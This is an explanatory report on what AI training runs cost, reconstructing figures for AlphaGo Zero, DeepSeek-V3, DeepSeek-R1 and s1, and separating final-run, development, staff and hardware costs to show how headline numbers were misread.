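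The other inputs are less certain. According to DeepMind's paper, AlphaGo Zero used four TPUs in matches. The blog post assumed that each training machine also had four and played one game at a time. If each machine played several games at once, the machine-hours would fall proportionally. The average of 211 moves is also uncertain. AlphaGo Zero resigned most lost games early, which shortened them, but its random play at the start of training could have produced very long games, up to the experiment's limit of 722 moves.

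The headline figure depends most on the assumption that each move took 0.8 seconds. Doubling the network's layers roughly doubles the work per simulation, so the assumption is reasonable if the machines and the number of simulations stayed the same. However, Silver and colleagues used 0.4 seconds per search in the games that measured the longer run's progress. If the training games also took 0.4 seconds per move, the estimate falls to $17.7 million.

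Two omitted parts of the runs are small. Testing every new version over 400 games adds about 280,000 games to the shorter run and 1.24 million to the longer one, increases of 6% and 4%. The 64 GPUs that adjusted the network used about 4,600 GPU-hours in the shorter run. Even at $6.50 per GPU-hour, they would have cost only about $30,000.

### What $6.50 an hour bought

A bigger problem is that the blog post's estimates may use four times the correct hourly price. They use $6.50 an hour for each of a machine's four TPUs, or $26 for the machine. AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units* (2018) quotes Google's February 2018 announcement, in which $6.50 an hour rented a "Cloud TPU" containing four chips. If the machine's TPUs were single chips, all four were equivalent to one Cloud TPU and should cost $6.50 an hour in total. The estimates then fall to about $750,000 for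 the shorter run and $8.8 million for the longer one.

DeepMind probably used first-generation TPUs, each of which was a single chip. Silver and colleagues cited a paper about that generation when they described their hardware, and they submitted their own paper on 7 April 2017. AlphaZero, announced eight months later, still played its training games on first-generation TPUs. In 2017 Google also used "TPU" for a whole second-generation device with four chips, and the blog post's price would be right if DeepMind had used those.

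AnandTech's *Google Announces Cloud TPU v2 Beta Availability for Google Cloud Platform* shows that the TPUs customers could rent were second-generation. Feldman (2018), in *TPUs Go Public on Google Cloud*, described their launch as the first time a chip built specially for machine learning had become widely available. So the hardware DeepMind used probably had no hourly market price. The $6.50 rate gives a rough estimate of what an outsider would have paid in 2018 to repeat the run on newer chips, which was the blog post's stated purpose. Other teams later reproduced the result.

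Google's own cost was lower because it did not pay itself a profit margin. Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on rental prices were twice those based on amortised costs. If $6.50 covered four chips, that ratio would put the longer run at around $4 million. This adjustment is rough because Cottier and colleagues had to estimate the production cost of TPUs, which Google did not sell, and they considered those results less certain than their results for GPUs. Epoch AI also pointed out that Google had already paid to develop several generations of the chips, which an hourly production cost may leave out.

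### Counting the arithmetic

The FLOP count provides a check that does not depend on the time per move or the number of machines. Silver and colleagues described the network precisely enough to calculate it. Most of the work takes place in layers that apply 256 filters, each covering a three-by-three area and 256 channels of information, to all 361 points on the board. One such layer needs:

361 × 9 × 256 × 256 × 2 = about 426 million FLOP

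The final factor of 2 counts a multiplication and an addition at each step. The smaller network has 38 of these layers and uses about 16 billion FLOP to evaluate a position. The larger network has 78 layers and uses about 33 billion. With 1,600 evaluations per move and 211 moves per game, the shorter run used about 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP and the longer one about 3.3 × 10^23. The longer run used about a tenth as much compute as the pre-training of Beam, Reflection AI's 2026 language model.

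Adjusting the network adds less than 1% to either total. Almost all of AlphaGo Zero's computing went into playing games to produce its own training data.

The same arithmetic helps test the two interpretations of "four TPUs". At 0.4 seconds per move, a machine with the smaller network performed about 65 trillion operations per second. A four-chip Cloud TPU has a peak of 180 trillion, so utilisation would have been 36% if the machine had one of them and 9% if it had four. The 36% figure is closer to normal, but 9% is possible because the program evaluated only eight positions at a time, and small batches leave much of a chip idle. Neither percentage applies directly if DeepMind used first-generation chips.

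Later dollar estimates were much lower than the blog post's. Epoch AI's 2023 analysis treated AlphaGo Zero as unusually expensive for its time, but the highest cost it calculated for any of 124 systems was $3.27 million, for Google's language model Minerva. Its figure for AlphaGo Zero must therefore have been less than a tenth of $35 million. Much of the gap comes from Epoch AI's method, which applied its two-year rule to the purchase price of typical GPUs, assumed 35% utilisation, and left out electricity and a cloud provider's profit.

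### The $25 million figure

People also often quote a hardware cost of $25 million. The figure comes from *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go*, a news story Nature published on the same day as DeepMind's paper. The story attributed the estimate to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and applied it to the four TPUs.

That cannot be right, since it would make each TPU worth more than $6 million. AI Impacts calculated that renting a Cloud TPU continuously for three years would cost $171,000. Renting four would cost $684,000, even with Google's profit included.

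Hassabis may have meant the cost of the cluster that played the training games. At $25 million, the 6,380 TPUs would have cost about $3,900 each, which is a believable price for a TPU and its share of the surrounding server. This is a guess, because Nature did not print his calculation.

If the guess is correct, $25 million is an acquisition cost, and only part of it is attributable to AlphaGo Zero. Spreading the $25 million evenly over two years gives about $100,000 for three days and $1.4 million for 40 days. Cottier and colleagues' slower rate of depreciation gives about $900,000 for the 40 days, excluding electricity.

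| Basis of the estimate | Shorter run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post: $6.50 an hour for each TPU | $3.0 million | $35.4 million |
| The same, with 0.4 seconds per move in both runs | $3.0 million | $17.7 million |
| $6.50 an hour for four chips | $0.75 million | $8.8 million |
| $25 million cluster, spread over two years | $0.10 million | $1.4 million |

The first three rows are estimates of what a customer would have paid, and the last is an estimate of Google's own expense. A reasonable estimate for the longer run is $9 million to $35 million for a customer in 2018, but Google more likely spent a few million dollars.

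### Experiments outside the two runs

All of these estimates cover final runs only. DeepMind's paper mentions several other pieces of work, although it does not give their computing costs.

The team first trained a network in a preliminary run and used it to choose settings for the search. Before the 40-day run, the team chose those settings again using the network from the three-day run. The three-day run was a result in its own right, but it was also preparation for the longer one, so its cost is part of the development cost of the strongest AlphaGo Zero.

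The team also trained a network for three days on games between humans, to compare imitation with self-play. Another experiment compared four network designs using 2 million games, which the paper attributes to a previous run of AlphaGo Zero after 72 hours of training. If that run was separate from the three-day run in the table, DeepMind paid for at least one more run of about the same size.

The failed attempts are harder to measure. Programs that learn only by playing themselves tend to be unstable, because a new version can learn to beat the previous one while forgetting how to beat older ones. Silver said on Reddit that DeepMind's first attempts had this problem and that the team "tried many experiments" before finding a method that worked. DeepMind has not released logs like those for Moshi or Olmo 3, so nobody outside the company can calculate the ratio of total development cost to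 final-run cost. Moshi's record suggests the ratio may have been high, since AlphaGo Zero's method was also new.

### Three years of AlphaGo

DeepMind began work on AlphaGo in about 2014, though the start is hard to date exactly because Silver had already written a doctoral thesis on computer Go in 2009. In 2015 he and Aja Huang, who both later worked on AlphaGo Zero, helped write a conference paper on choosing Go moves with a neural network.

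| Date | Event | Hardware used to play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2014 | DeepMind starts the project | | |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo Fan beats Fan Hui, the European champion | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo Lee beats Lee Sedol 4–1 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| January 2017 | AlphaGo Master beats top professionals 60–0 online | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| April 2017 | DeepMind submits the AlphaGo Zero paper | | |
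| May 2017 | AlphaGo Master beats Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| October 2017 | DeepMind publishes AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

Elo measures playing strength, and a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games. According to Wikipedia, DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition after its match against Ke Jie.

The project had therefore lasted about three years when DeepMind submitted the paper, 18 months after the match against Fan Hui. By comparison, the longer training run took 40 days.

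The hardware column describes the machines that played matches, so it isn't evidence that training became cheaper. Silver and Hassabis (2017) used the same numbers in *AlphaGo Zero* to show that the program had become more efficient. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told *Nature* that AlphaGo Zero had surpassed earlier versions with less training time and computing power. The claim about time has support, since AlphaGo Lee trained for several months. But DeepMind did not disclose how much hardware AlphaGo Lee used during those months, so its total computing could have been higher or lower than AlphaGo Zero's.

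### What Zero kept and what it dropped

AlphaGo Zero was trained without the records of human games that earlier versions had started from. Its input was only the positions of the stones, their recent history and whose turn it was, without the features that researchers had previously designed using their knowledge of Go. It also used its network to judge positions, whereas earlier versions had relied partly on rollouts, which are fast games played to the end with simple rules for choosing moves.

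AlphaGo Zero kept the central idea of combining a neural network with tree search. Its rule for choosing which move to explore next was almost identical to AlphaGo Fan's. AlphaGo Lee had already learned to predict winners from games the program played against itself, and DeepMind had repeated that process several times. Silver and colleagues called this a first step towards AlphaGo Zero's method.

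AlphaGo Master, the program most similar to AlphaGo Zero, used the same network design, learning algorithm and search algorithm, but also used human games, handcrafted features and rollouts. DeepMind therefore already had most of AlphaGo Zero's methods by January 2017, when AlphaGo Master was winning its online games.

A comparison of network designs indicates how much AlphaGo Zero's network design improved its play. AlphaGo Lee used separate networks to choose moves and predict winners. Replacing their older design with residual layers, a technique from image recognition that makes very deep networks easier to train, added more than 600 Elo points. Combining the two networks into one added about 600 more. Every design trained on the same games, so these gains did not come from better data.

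A Reddit user asked whether DeepMind could have created AlphaGo Zero without the earlier versions. Julian Schrittwieser, one of its main developers, did not answer directly, but said that the team had learned a lot from all of them and had combined those lessons in the new program.

### The cost of the people

DeepMind's accounts and the paper's list of 17 authors allow a rough estimate of staff costs. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* reports that DeepMind spent £104.7 million (about $137 million) in 2016 on pay and related costs, including travel, office hardware and software.

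The number of employees is less clear. *DeepMind's financials hint just how much tech giants are willing to spend (2017)* puts it at 500 to 600 in October 2017. Dividing the 2016 spending by 600 gives about $228,000 per person. This is probably too low, because the average headcount for 2016 was probably well below 600: it rose from about 100 in 2014 to more than 700, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's CEO told Prince Harry his AI lab now employs 700 staff*. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* cites a New York Times estimate of $345,000 per employee, which matches the 2016 accounts if DeepMind had about 400 staff.

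If all 17 authors had worked only on AlphaGo Zero for the 13 months between the Lee Sedol match and the paper's submission, they would have cost $4.2–$6.4 million, at $228,000–$345,000 a year each. That probably overstates their time, because the team was also developing AlphaGo Master, and nine of the authors, including Hassabis, managed or advised on the project. If they spent an average of 20% of their time on AlphaGo Zero, the median that Cottier and colleagues assumed for most of their models, the cost falls to about $1 million.

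A team of the same size working full-time for all three years of the AlphaGo project would have cost $12–$18 million. The true cost could have been higher, because the author list leaves out people who maintained DeepMind's computers or helped in other ways. DeepMind's accounts give a firmer upper limit for part of the period. Its staff and related costs across all projects were £44.2 million in 2015 and £104.7 million in 2016, about £149 million in total.

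Whether computing or staff cost more depends on how the computing is priced. At the blog post's rental rate, the 40-day run cost more than the highest of these staff estimates. If the cluster's $25 million cost is spread over two years, the same run cost $1.4 million, as much as DeepMind would have spent on 17 full-time researchers in three to five months.

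## What did DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million pay for?

DeepSeek-V3 is a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek put the model's training cost at $5.576 million, which is what the computing for the final training run would have cost to rent. The figure leaves out experiments, staff, earlier models and buying the machines. V3's development cost was probably tens of millions of dollars, and the chips that DeepSeek shared with its parent, a hedge fund, may have cost more than a billion. In January 2025, commentators and investors compared these different kinds of figures as if they measured the same thing.

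### Rebuilding the sum

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls. According to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, the H800 computes as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek's technical report lists the hours for three stages and assumes a rent of $2 per GPU-hour:

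| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens at 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion, which took the cluster about 54 days. Context extension trained the model further on longer texts so that it could handle 128,000 tokens at once. Post-training took the equivalent of less than two and a half hours on the whole cluster. It used reasoning examples from DeepSeek's R1 models, which had their own costs.

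DeepSeek stated in the same report that the total covers only V3's "official training" and excludes earlier research and ablations on architectures, algorithms and data. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Nathan Lambert, who works on the Olmo models, gave an example of how much work this can leave out. His team fine-tuned about 1,000 models for Tülu 3, another open project, before settling on a post-training recipe, and a table like DeepSeek's would include only one of those runs.

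The reported hours are plausible for a model of this size. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Doing this in 2.664 million GPU-hours requires about 35% of the H800's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is an ordinary level of utilisation. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict a similar figure of about 2.5 million GPU-hours. Its dollar estimate was $2.9 million because it assumed a much lower price per GPU-hour.

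These checks depend on DeepSeek's own count of the training tokens. Dario Amodei, chief executive of rival developer Anthropic, accepted the $6 million figure at face value, though he pointed out that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of tokens (Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*).

The price per GPU-hour is more of an assumption than the number of hours. Heise's *DeepSeek* called the $2 rent hypothetical because DeepSeek described the cluster as its own. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu used for other companies, the same hours would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

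The run's cost can also be estimated from the purchase price of the chips. At the $30,000 per H100 that Interconnects assumed, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, excluding servers and networking. Under Cottier and colleagues' depreciation formula, about $3 million of that would count toward V3, excluding electricity. The final run therefore cost roughly $3 million or $5.6 million, depending on the method, and the cluster would cost at least ten times either amount to buy.

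### How the figure travelled

AI researchers noticed the $5.6 million figure at once. Willison, in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, called it by far the most interesting detail in the report and concluded that a developer could now train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it a "joke of a budget", according to Fortune (2026). He was careful to compare V3's GPU-hours with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

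Investors reacted a month later, after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. DeepSeek did not disclose at the time how much computing R1 had used, and the V3 figure came to stand for the cost of the company's work in general. Nvidia's shares fell about 17% on 27 January 2025, cutting the company's value by half a trillion dollars. Fortune reported that technology stocks had lost $1 trillion at one point.

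The comparisons had also become looser by then. *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* (Lyons, 2025) traced one to remarks by two American chief executives. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and Amodei had said that current models cost about $100 million and that some in training would cost closer to $1 billion. So V3 seemed to have cost about 5% as much as GPT-4. Others claimed that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what had cost American companies billions.

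It is hard to say how much of the fall in Nvidia's share price was due to the figure, which had already been public for a month. R1 also drew attention for other reasons. Amodei suspected that one was that R1 showed users its chain of reasoning, while OpenAI's o1 hid its own. He found the fall "baffling", because he expected companies to spend any savings on training better models.

Some later criticism blamed DeepSeek for how other people had used the number. Bank of America called the $5.58 million claim "misleading" because it omitted research and experiments, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, but DeepSeek had plainly stated that omission in its report. Lambert added a note to his post clarifying that he objected mostly to the public reaction.

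### What the critics counted

The largest counter-estimates came from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. Patel and colleagues wrote that they were confident DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. They also estimated that its servers cost about $1.6 billion in total and that operating them cost another $944 million.

The estimates start from a count of chips. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with many more H20s on order. The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell to China. If 50,000 chips cost $1.6 billion, each would cost $32,000, a reasonable price for a chip and its share of a server.

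The count is hard to check because the detailed model behind it is a paid product. It is also politically sensitive because the United States had never allowed H100s to be exported to China, so any that DeepSeek held would have been smuggled. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the export rules. It is also unclear how the $500 million and the $1.6 billion fit together. The first may be a cautious minimum and the second a best estimate, possibly including machines on order. The article's public text gives no period for the $944 million.

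Amodei's hardware figure is not independent evidence, because he repeated the reported count of 50,000 chips. He said he could not be certain of that count, and valued the chips at about $1 billion. Lambert cited outside estimates equivalent to 20,000 to 50,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and the upper end of that range also came from SemiAnalysis.

Lambert came closest to estimating what V3 had cost. He thought the pre-training experiments had probably used two to four times the computing that DeepSeek reported. At $2 per GPU-hour, the experiments would have cost $11–22 million, or $17–28 million with the final run. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a count from DeepSeek's logs, but it implies a total three to five times the cost of the final run, slightly below the ratio of 5.6 that the Allen Institute recorded for Olmo 3.

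Including staff costs would raise the estimate further. If staff accounted for 25–28% of combined spending on staff and computing, as at MiniMax and Z.ai, V3's development cost would be roughly $22–39 million. This estimate still omits the experiments behind V3's post-training and the R1 model that supplied reasoning examples.

Lambert also estimated that running the whole company for a year cost closer to $500 million. He based this on the likely cost of its chips and the 139 technical authors named in the V3 report, but warned that he knew little about the cost of doing business in China.

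| Figure | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $5.6 million | V3's final-run cost at an assumed rent | DeepSeek's reported hours |
| $17–28 million | Final run plus pre-training experiments | Lambert's judgement |
| About $500 million | One year of the company's operations | Lambert's rough estimate |
| Over $500 million | Hardware spending over the company's history | SemiAnalysis' estimate |
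| About $1 billion | Purchase price of 50,000 chips | Amodei, using the reported count |
| About $1.6 billion | Purchase price of all servers | SemiAnalysis' estimate |
| $944 million | Operating those servers, period unstated | SemiAnalysis' estimate |

### Where both comparisons fail

The claim that DeepSeek did for $6 million what cost others billions compares the cost of a final run with entire budgets. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, roughly 900 times the cost of V3's final run but only ten times Lambert's figure of $500 million for a year of DeepSeek's operations. Including OpenAI's staff and other costs would make the second ratio somewhat larger.

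Even a factor of ten does not fit well with Amodei's conclusion that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American labs. He based this conclusion on DeepSeek's chip count, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of the largest American developers' counts. Interconnects estimated American technology companies' annual AI spending at close to $10 billion or more.

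The comparison with GPT-4 is harder because Altman did not explain what his $100 million included. Lyons pointed out that it could cover only the final run, since 30,000 GPUs at $3 an hour for 50 days would cost $108 million. In that case both figures would cover the same thing, but for models released 21 months apart.

Cottier and colleagues estimate the amortised cost of GPT-4's final run at $40 million. Doubling that gives a rough rental cost of $80 million, or 14 times V3's. Amodei guesses that the cost of reaching a given level of ability has recently been falling fourfold a year, which would be about elevenfold over the 21 months between the two models' releases. V3 was also a better model than the original GPT-4, so it did somewhat better than that trend, though the GPT-4 estimate is too uncertain to say by how much.

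Critics who countered the $5.6 million figure with $1.6 billion made the opposite mistake. The $1.6 billion is the cost of buying the machines, and Patel and colleagues themselves wrote that DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, used the chips for trading, research, training and serving customers. If there were 50,000 chips, they could supply 438 million GPU-hours a year, and V3's final run used 0.6% of that. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the rest went into developing V3.

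Counting the purchase price of all a developer's chips toward one model, as critics did with DeepSeek-V3, would make any model look expensive. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 16,000 H100s, which would cost at least $480 million at $30,000 each. Meta owned even more chips in total, but critics did not propose counting them all toward Llama's cost.

### Comparing final runs with final runs

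Llama 3.1 405B is the most useful comparison because Meta also published its GPU-hours. Training it took 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many as V3, though Karpathy and others judged it to be slightly weaker than V3. At $2 an hour, Llama's final run would have cost about $62 million.

The reason for the gap is simple. Llama is a dense model, which means that every token passes through all 405 billion parameters. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model: it has 671 billion parameters, but it divides many of them into small networks called experts and sends each token through only a few. That leaves 37 billion parameters in use at a time. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, gives final-run figures for two other open models, which make it possible to extend the comparison:

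| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | GPU-hours | FLOP per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2.79 million | 1.2 × 10^18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 30.84 million | 1.2 × 10^18 |
| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 million | 1.1 × 10^18 |
| Olmo 3.1 | 32 billion | 6.1 trillion | 1.38 million | 0.9 × 10^18 |

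The last column assumes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. V3 and Llama did almost exactly the same amount of arithmetic per GPU-hour, so nearly all of V3's elevenfold saving came from needing less arithmetic rather than from doing it faster on each chip.

Matching Llama's rate was an achievement, because a mixture-of-experts model is harder to run efficiently. The experts sit on different chips, so the chips must constantly send tokens to one another, and the H800's connections were slow. Lyons explains that DeepSeek dealt with this by limiting each token to experts on at most four servers, scheduling computation to overlap with communication, and writing low-level code to control how data moved. Even so, 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip handled communication instead of arithmetic.

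DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This can nearly double a chip's speed, but rounding errors can spoil the training, so the team kept the more sensitive calculations at higher precision. The time chips spent communicating probably offset much of the speed gain.

Not all of these ideas were new or unique to DeepSeek. Mixture-of-experts models had existed for years, and Patel and colleagues wrote that leading American labs already trained with 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek had tested V3's basic design in V2, which it released in May 2024. A team spent several months developing one part of that design, multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs when it answers users. The $5.6 million does not include that work.

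*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) used the comparison between V3 and Llama to argue that better algorithms could keep improving models even if computing power stopped growing. Lambert's account suggests a limit to that argument, because he thinks V3 could not have existed without plenty of spare computing power for large experiments. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, also said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

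### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

V3 cost far less to train than Llama. The two releases were five months apart, and if training costs fell fourfold a year, they would fall by less than half in that time. Meta's choice of a dense design explains much of the difference, so Llama's cost was a poor guide to the lowest cost other labs could achieve.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is closer to DeepSeek-V3 in date and quality, but its cost is known only roughly. Amodei wrote that it cost "a few $10M's" to train and that it did not rely on a larger or more expensive model. He appears to mean the cost of training that one model, which is the same scope as DeepSeek's figure, but he did not explain how he priced the computing.

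His argument that V3 was "on-trend at best" has two steps. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote the essay in January 2025, and given the usual fall in costs, he expected an equally good model to be three to four times cheaper to train by then. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, by enough to halve the expected training cost again, so on his estimate a model like V3 would be six to eight times cheaper to train than Sonnet.

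| If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost | V3 was cheaper by | Trend for an equal model | Trend with Amodei's quality adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 3.6 times | 3–4 times | 6–8 times |
| $30 million | 5.4 times | 3–4 times | 6–8 times |
| $50 million | 9.0 times | 3–4 times | 6–8 times |

Assuming Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 beats the trend if the two models were equally good but falls short if Amodei's twofold quality adjustment is right. Even with that adjustment, V3 no longer falls short if the trend is applied only over the 7 to 10 months that he put between V3 and the American models it matched, because the expected saving is then about 4.5 to 6.3 times. Published tests did not settle how V3's quality compared with Sonnet's. Willison described their scores as comparable, and Lambert was impressed that V3 beat both Sonnet and GPT-4o on several hard tests. Amodei replied that Sonnet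 remained much better at practical programming and in many of Anthropic's internal tests.

Amodei had reasons to play down V3, since he ran a competitor and argued in the same essay for stricter controls on chip exports to China. Unlike his readers, he also knew Sonnet's true cost. Lyons noted that American labs that needed investors gained from quoting high costs, while a self-funded Chinese lab with few chips gained from quoting low costs.

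V3's efficiency was real, and it was within a factor of about two of what the trend predicted from the best closed models. Patel and colleagues credited DeepSeek with reaching that combination of cost and ability first. Others soon reported similar figures. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss, the open model OpenAI released in August 2025, which is a quarter fewer than V3 used.

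### What DeepSeek and Moonshot reported next

DeepSeek put V3's GPU-hours in the abstract of its report, but gave training cost less prominence for later base models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives the post-training budget only as a ratio, more than 10% of the pre-training cost, compared with about 0.2% for V3. If that refers to V3's pre-training cost, the new budget was at least 266,000 GPU-hours, or $530,000. DeepSeek also continued pre-training on about 946 billion tokens, which would take another 170,000 GPU-hours at V3's rate.

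The company then released a preview of V4 in April 2026. The abstract of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) emphasises how efficiently the model handles long texts, but doesn't give the GPU-hours used for training. The published design allows a rough estimate of them. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3's. On the same chips as V3 and at the same efficiency, that would take about 8 million GPU-hours and cost about $16 million.

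The smaller V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. Training it would have cost about $4 million on the same assumptions, yet its base model outperformed V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's tests. The cost of reaching a given level of ability had continued to fall.

These estimates probably leave out some wasted time. DeepSeek reported that V3's training needed no rollbacks, in which a team returns to an earlier saved version of the model after something goes wrong. During V4's training, however, the error rate sometimes jumped, and the team had to roll back and switch temporarily to a method that added about 20% to the running time. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) again emphasized the cost of running the model for users.

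In November 2025, a similar figure circulated for Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. CNBC quoted an unnamed source who said the model had cost $4.6 million to train, and Willison and others repeated the figure. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, responded within days that this was "not an official number". He said the cost was hard to quantify because research and experiments made up a major part of it (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*).

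Moonshot's low-cost reputation became harder to justify when it launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported a price of $15 per million output tokens, compared with $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) also stresses that K3 came close to the best American models, as R1 had, but that Moonshot did not sell it at a discount.

Reporting on training costs has improved unevenly. That study gives V3's $5.576 million along with the costs it excludes, and cites the $294,000 that DeepSeek later disclosed for R1's reinforcement learning. *Buy versus Build an LLM* labels MiniMax-M1's $0.53 million as the cost of its reinforcement-learning stage, so readers can see that it does not cover the whole model.

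Some publications still misuse the figure. *LLMs4All* (2025), an academic survey, compared V3's $5.6 million with $50–100 million for GPT-4 and called V3 significantly more cost-efficient, without adjusting for the time between the two models. In its April 2026 story on V4, Fortune wrote that DeepSeek claimed to have trained V3 on "$5.6 million worth of processors". At $30,000 per chip, $5.6 million would have bought fewer than 190 of the 2,048 chips in the cluster.

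## Should a new model be charged for the models it was built on?

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cost $294,000 in computing, or about $5.9 million including V3, the model it was built on. The right figure depends on how to treat a cost that several models share. The choice is harder when another company paid for the earlier model.

### What the $294,000 covers

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 but first disclosed its training cost that September, when *Nature* published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025). The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the paper, breaks the sum down at the same $2 rent that DeepSeek had assumed for V3. The last two rows below add V3:

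| Item | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Disclosed total | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| Total including V3 | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

DeepSeek first built R1-Zero by training V3's base model on questions in mathematics, coding and logic, which it attempted 16 times each. Training rewarded correct final answers without showing the model any worked solutions. Its score on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

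For R1, the team went back to V3's base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples before applying reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 reasoning examples and added 200,000 of other kinds, some of them reused from V3. It then fine-tuned the base model on all 800,000 and finished with more reinforcement learning.

R1's final-run cost was about $5.65 million, because the chain of runs that produced it includes V3's pre-training and context extension. Its development cost also includes R1-Zero, the data creation, and trial runs on a 30-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek carried out those trial runs on A100 chips and did not report their cost. The $294,000 is therefore neither R1's final-run cost nor its development cost. If V3's own development cost $22–39 million, as estimated above, the $294,000 added about 1% to it.

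Some news coverage lost this distinction. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that the sum came on top of about $6 million for the base model, but its subheading gave $300,000 as the cost of making the model. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* compared the figure with the $100 million or more that Sam Altman had mentioned for OpenAI's models. Jacobs's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* made the same comparison and gave the training time as 80 hours. Eighty hours on 512 chips accounts for only the last $82,000 of the $294,000, and R1-Zero ran for another 198 hours.

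In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated that R1's added training cost about $1 million. That was reasonably close, apparently because two errors offset each other. Epoch AI assumed that each training step used 65,536 answers, when the true number was 512, and that reinforcement learning would use the chips about as efficiently as pre-training had. With the disclosed number of answers, its formula gives about 6 × 10^21 FLOP for R1-Zero, or roughly 2% of what the chips could have done at their peak 16-bit speed. Answers longer than the assumed 4,000 tokens would raise that share, but probably only to a few percent. This supports 1–10%, the lower of the two utilisation ranges that Denain and Wu gave for reinforcement learning.

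Epoch AI also argued that most of the difficulty was in getting a strong, cheap base model. If a model rarely reaches a correct answer, reinforcement learning has few successes to reinforce.

### A reasoning model for under $50

A few weeks after R1's release, Gizmodo's *New AI Reasoning Model Rivaling OpenAI Trained on Less Than $50* reported a much lower cost for another model, s1. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (*s1*, 2025) trained it in 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. That is just under 7 GPU-hours, or $14 at $2 per GPU-hour, so the headline was accurate about the training run.

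Muennighoff and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a finished model that Alibaba had released for anyone to download. Their teacher model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, supplied reasoning and answers for 59,029 questions. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade attempts and sort questions by topic. After discarding badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could already answer, they chose 1,000 examples across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning.

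The $50 covers neither those models nor the team's experiments. In one experiment, the team trained on all 59,000 examples and found no substantial gain over the chosen 1,000. In others, it chose 1,000 examples by simpler methods, such as picking them at random, and these methods lowered the AIME score by about 30% on average. The final run was cheap partly because the team had learned which examples it could leave out.

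| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the base | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 after training | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
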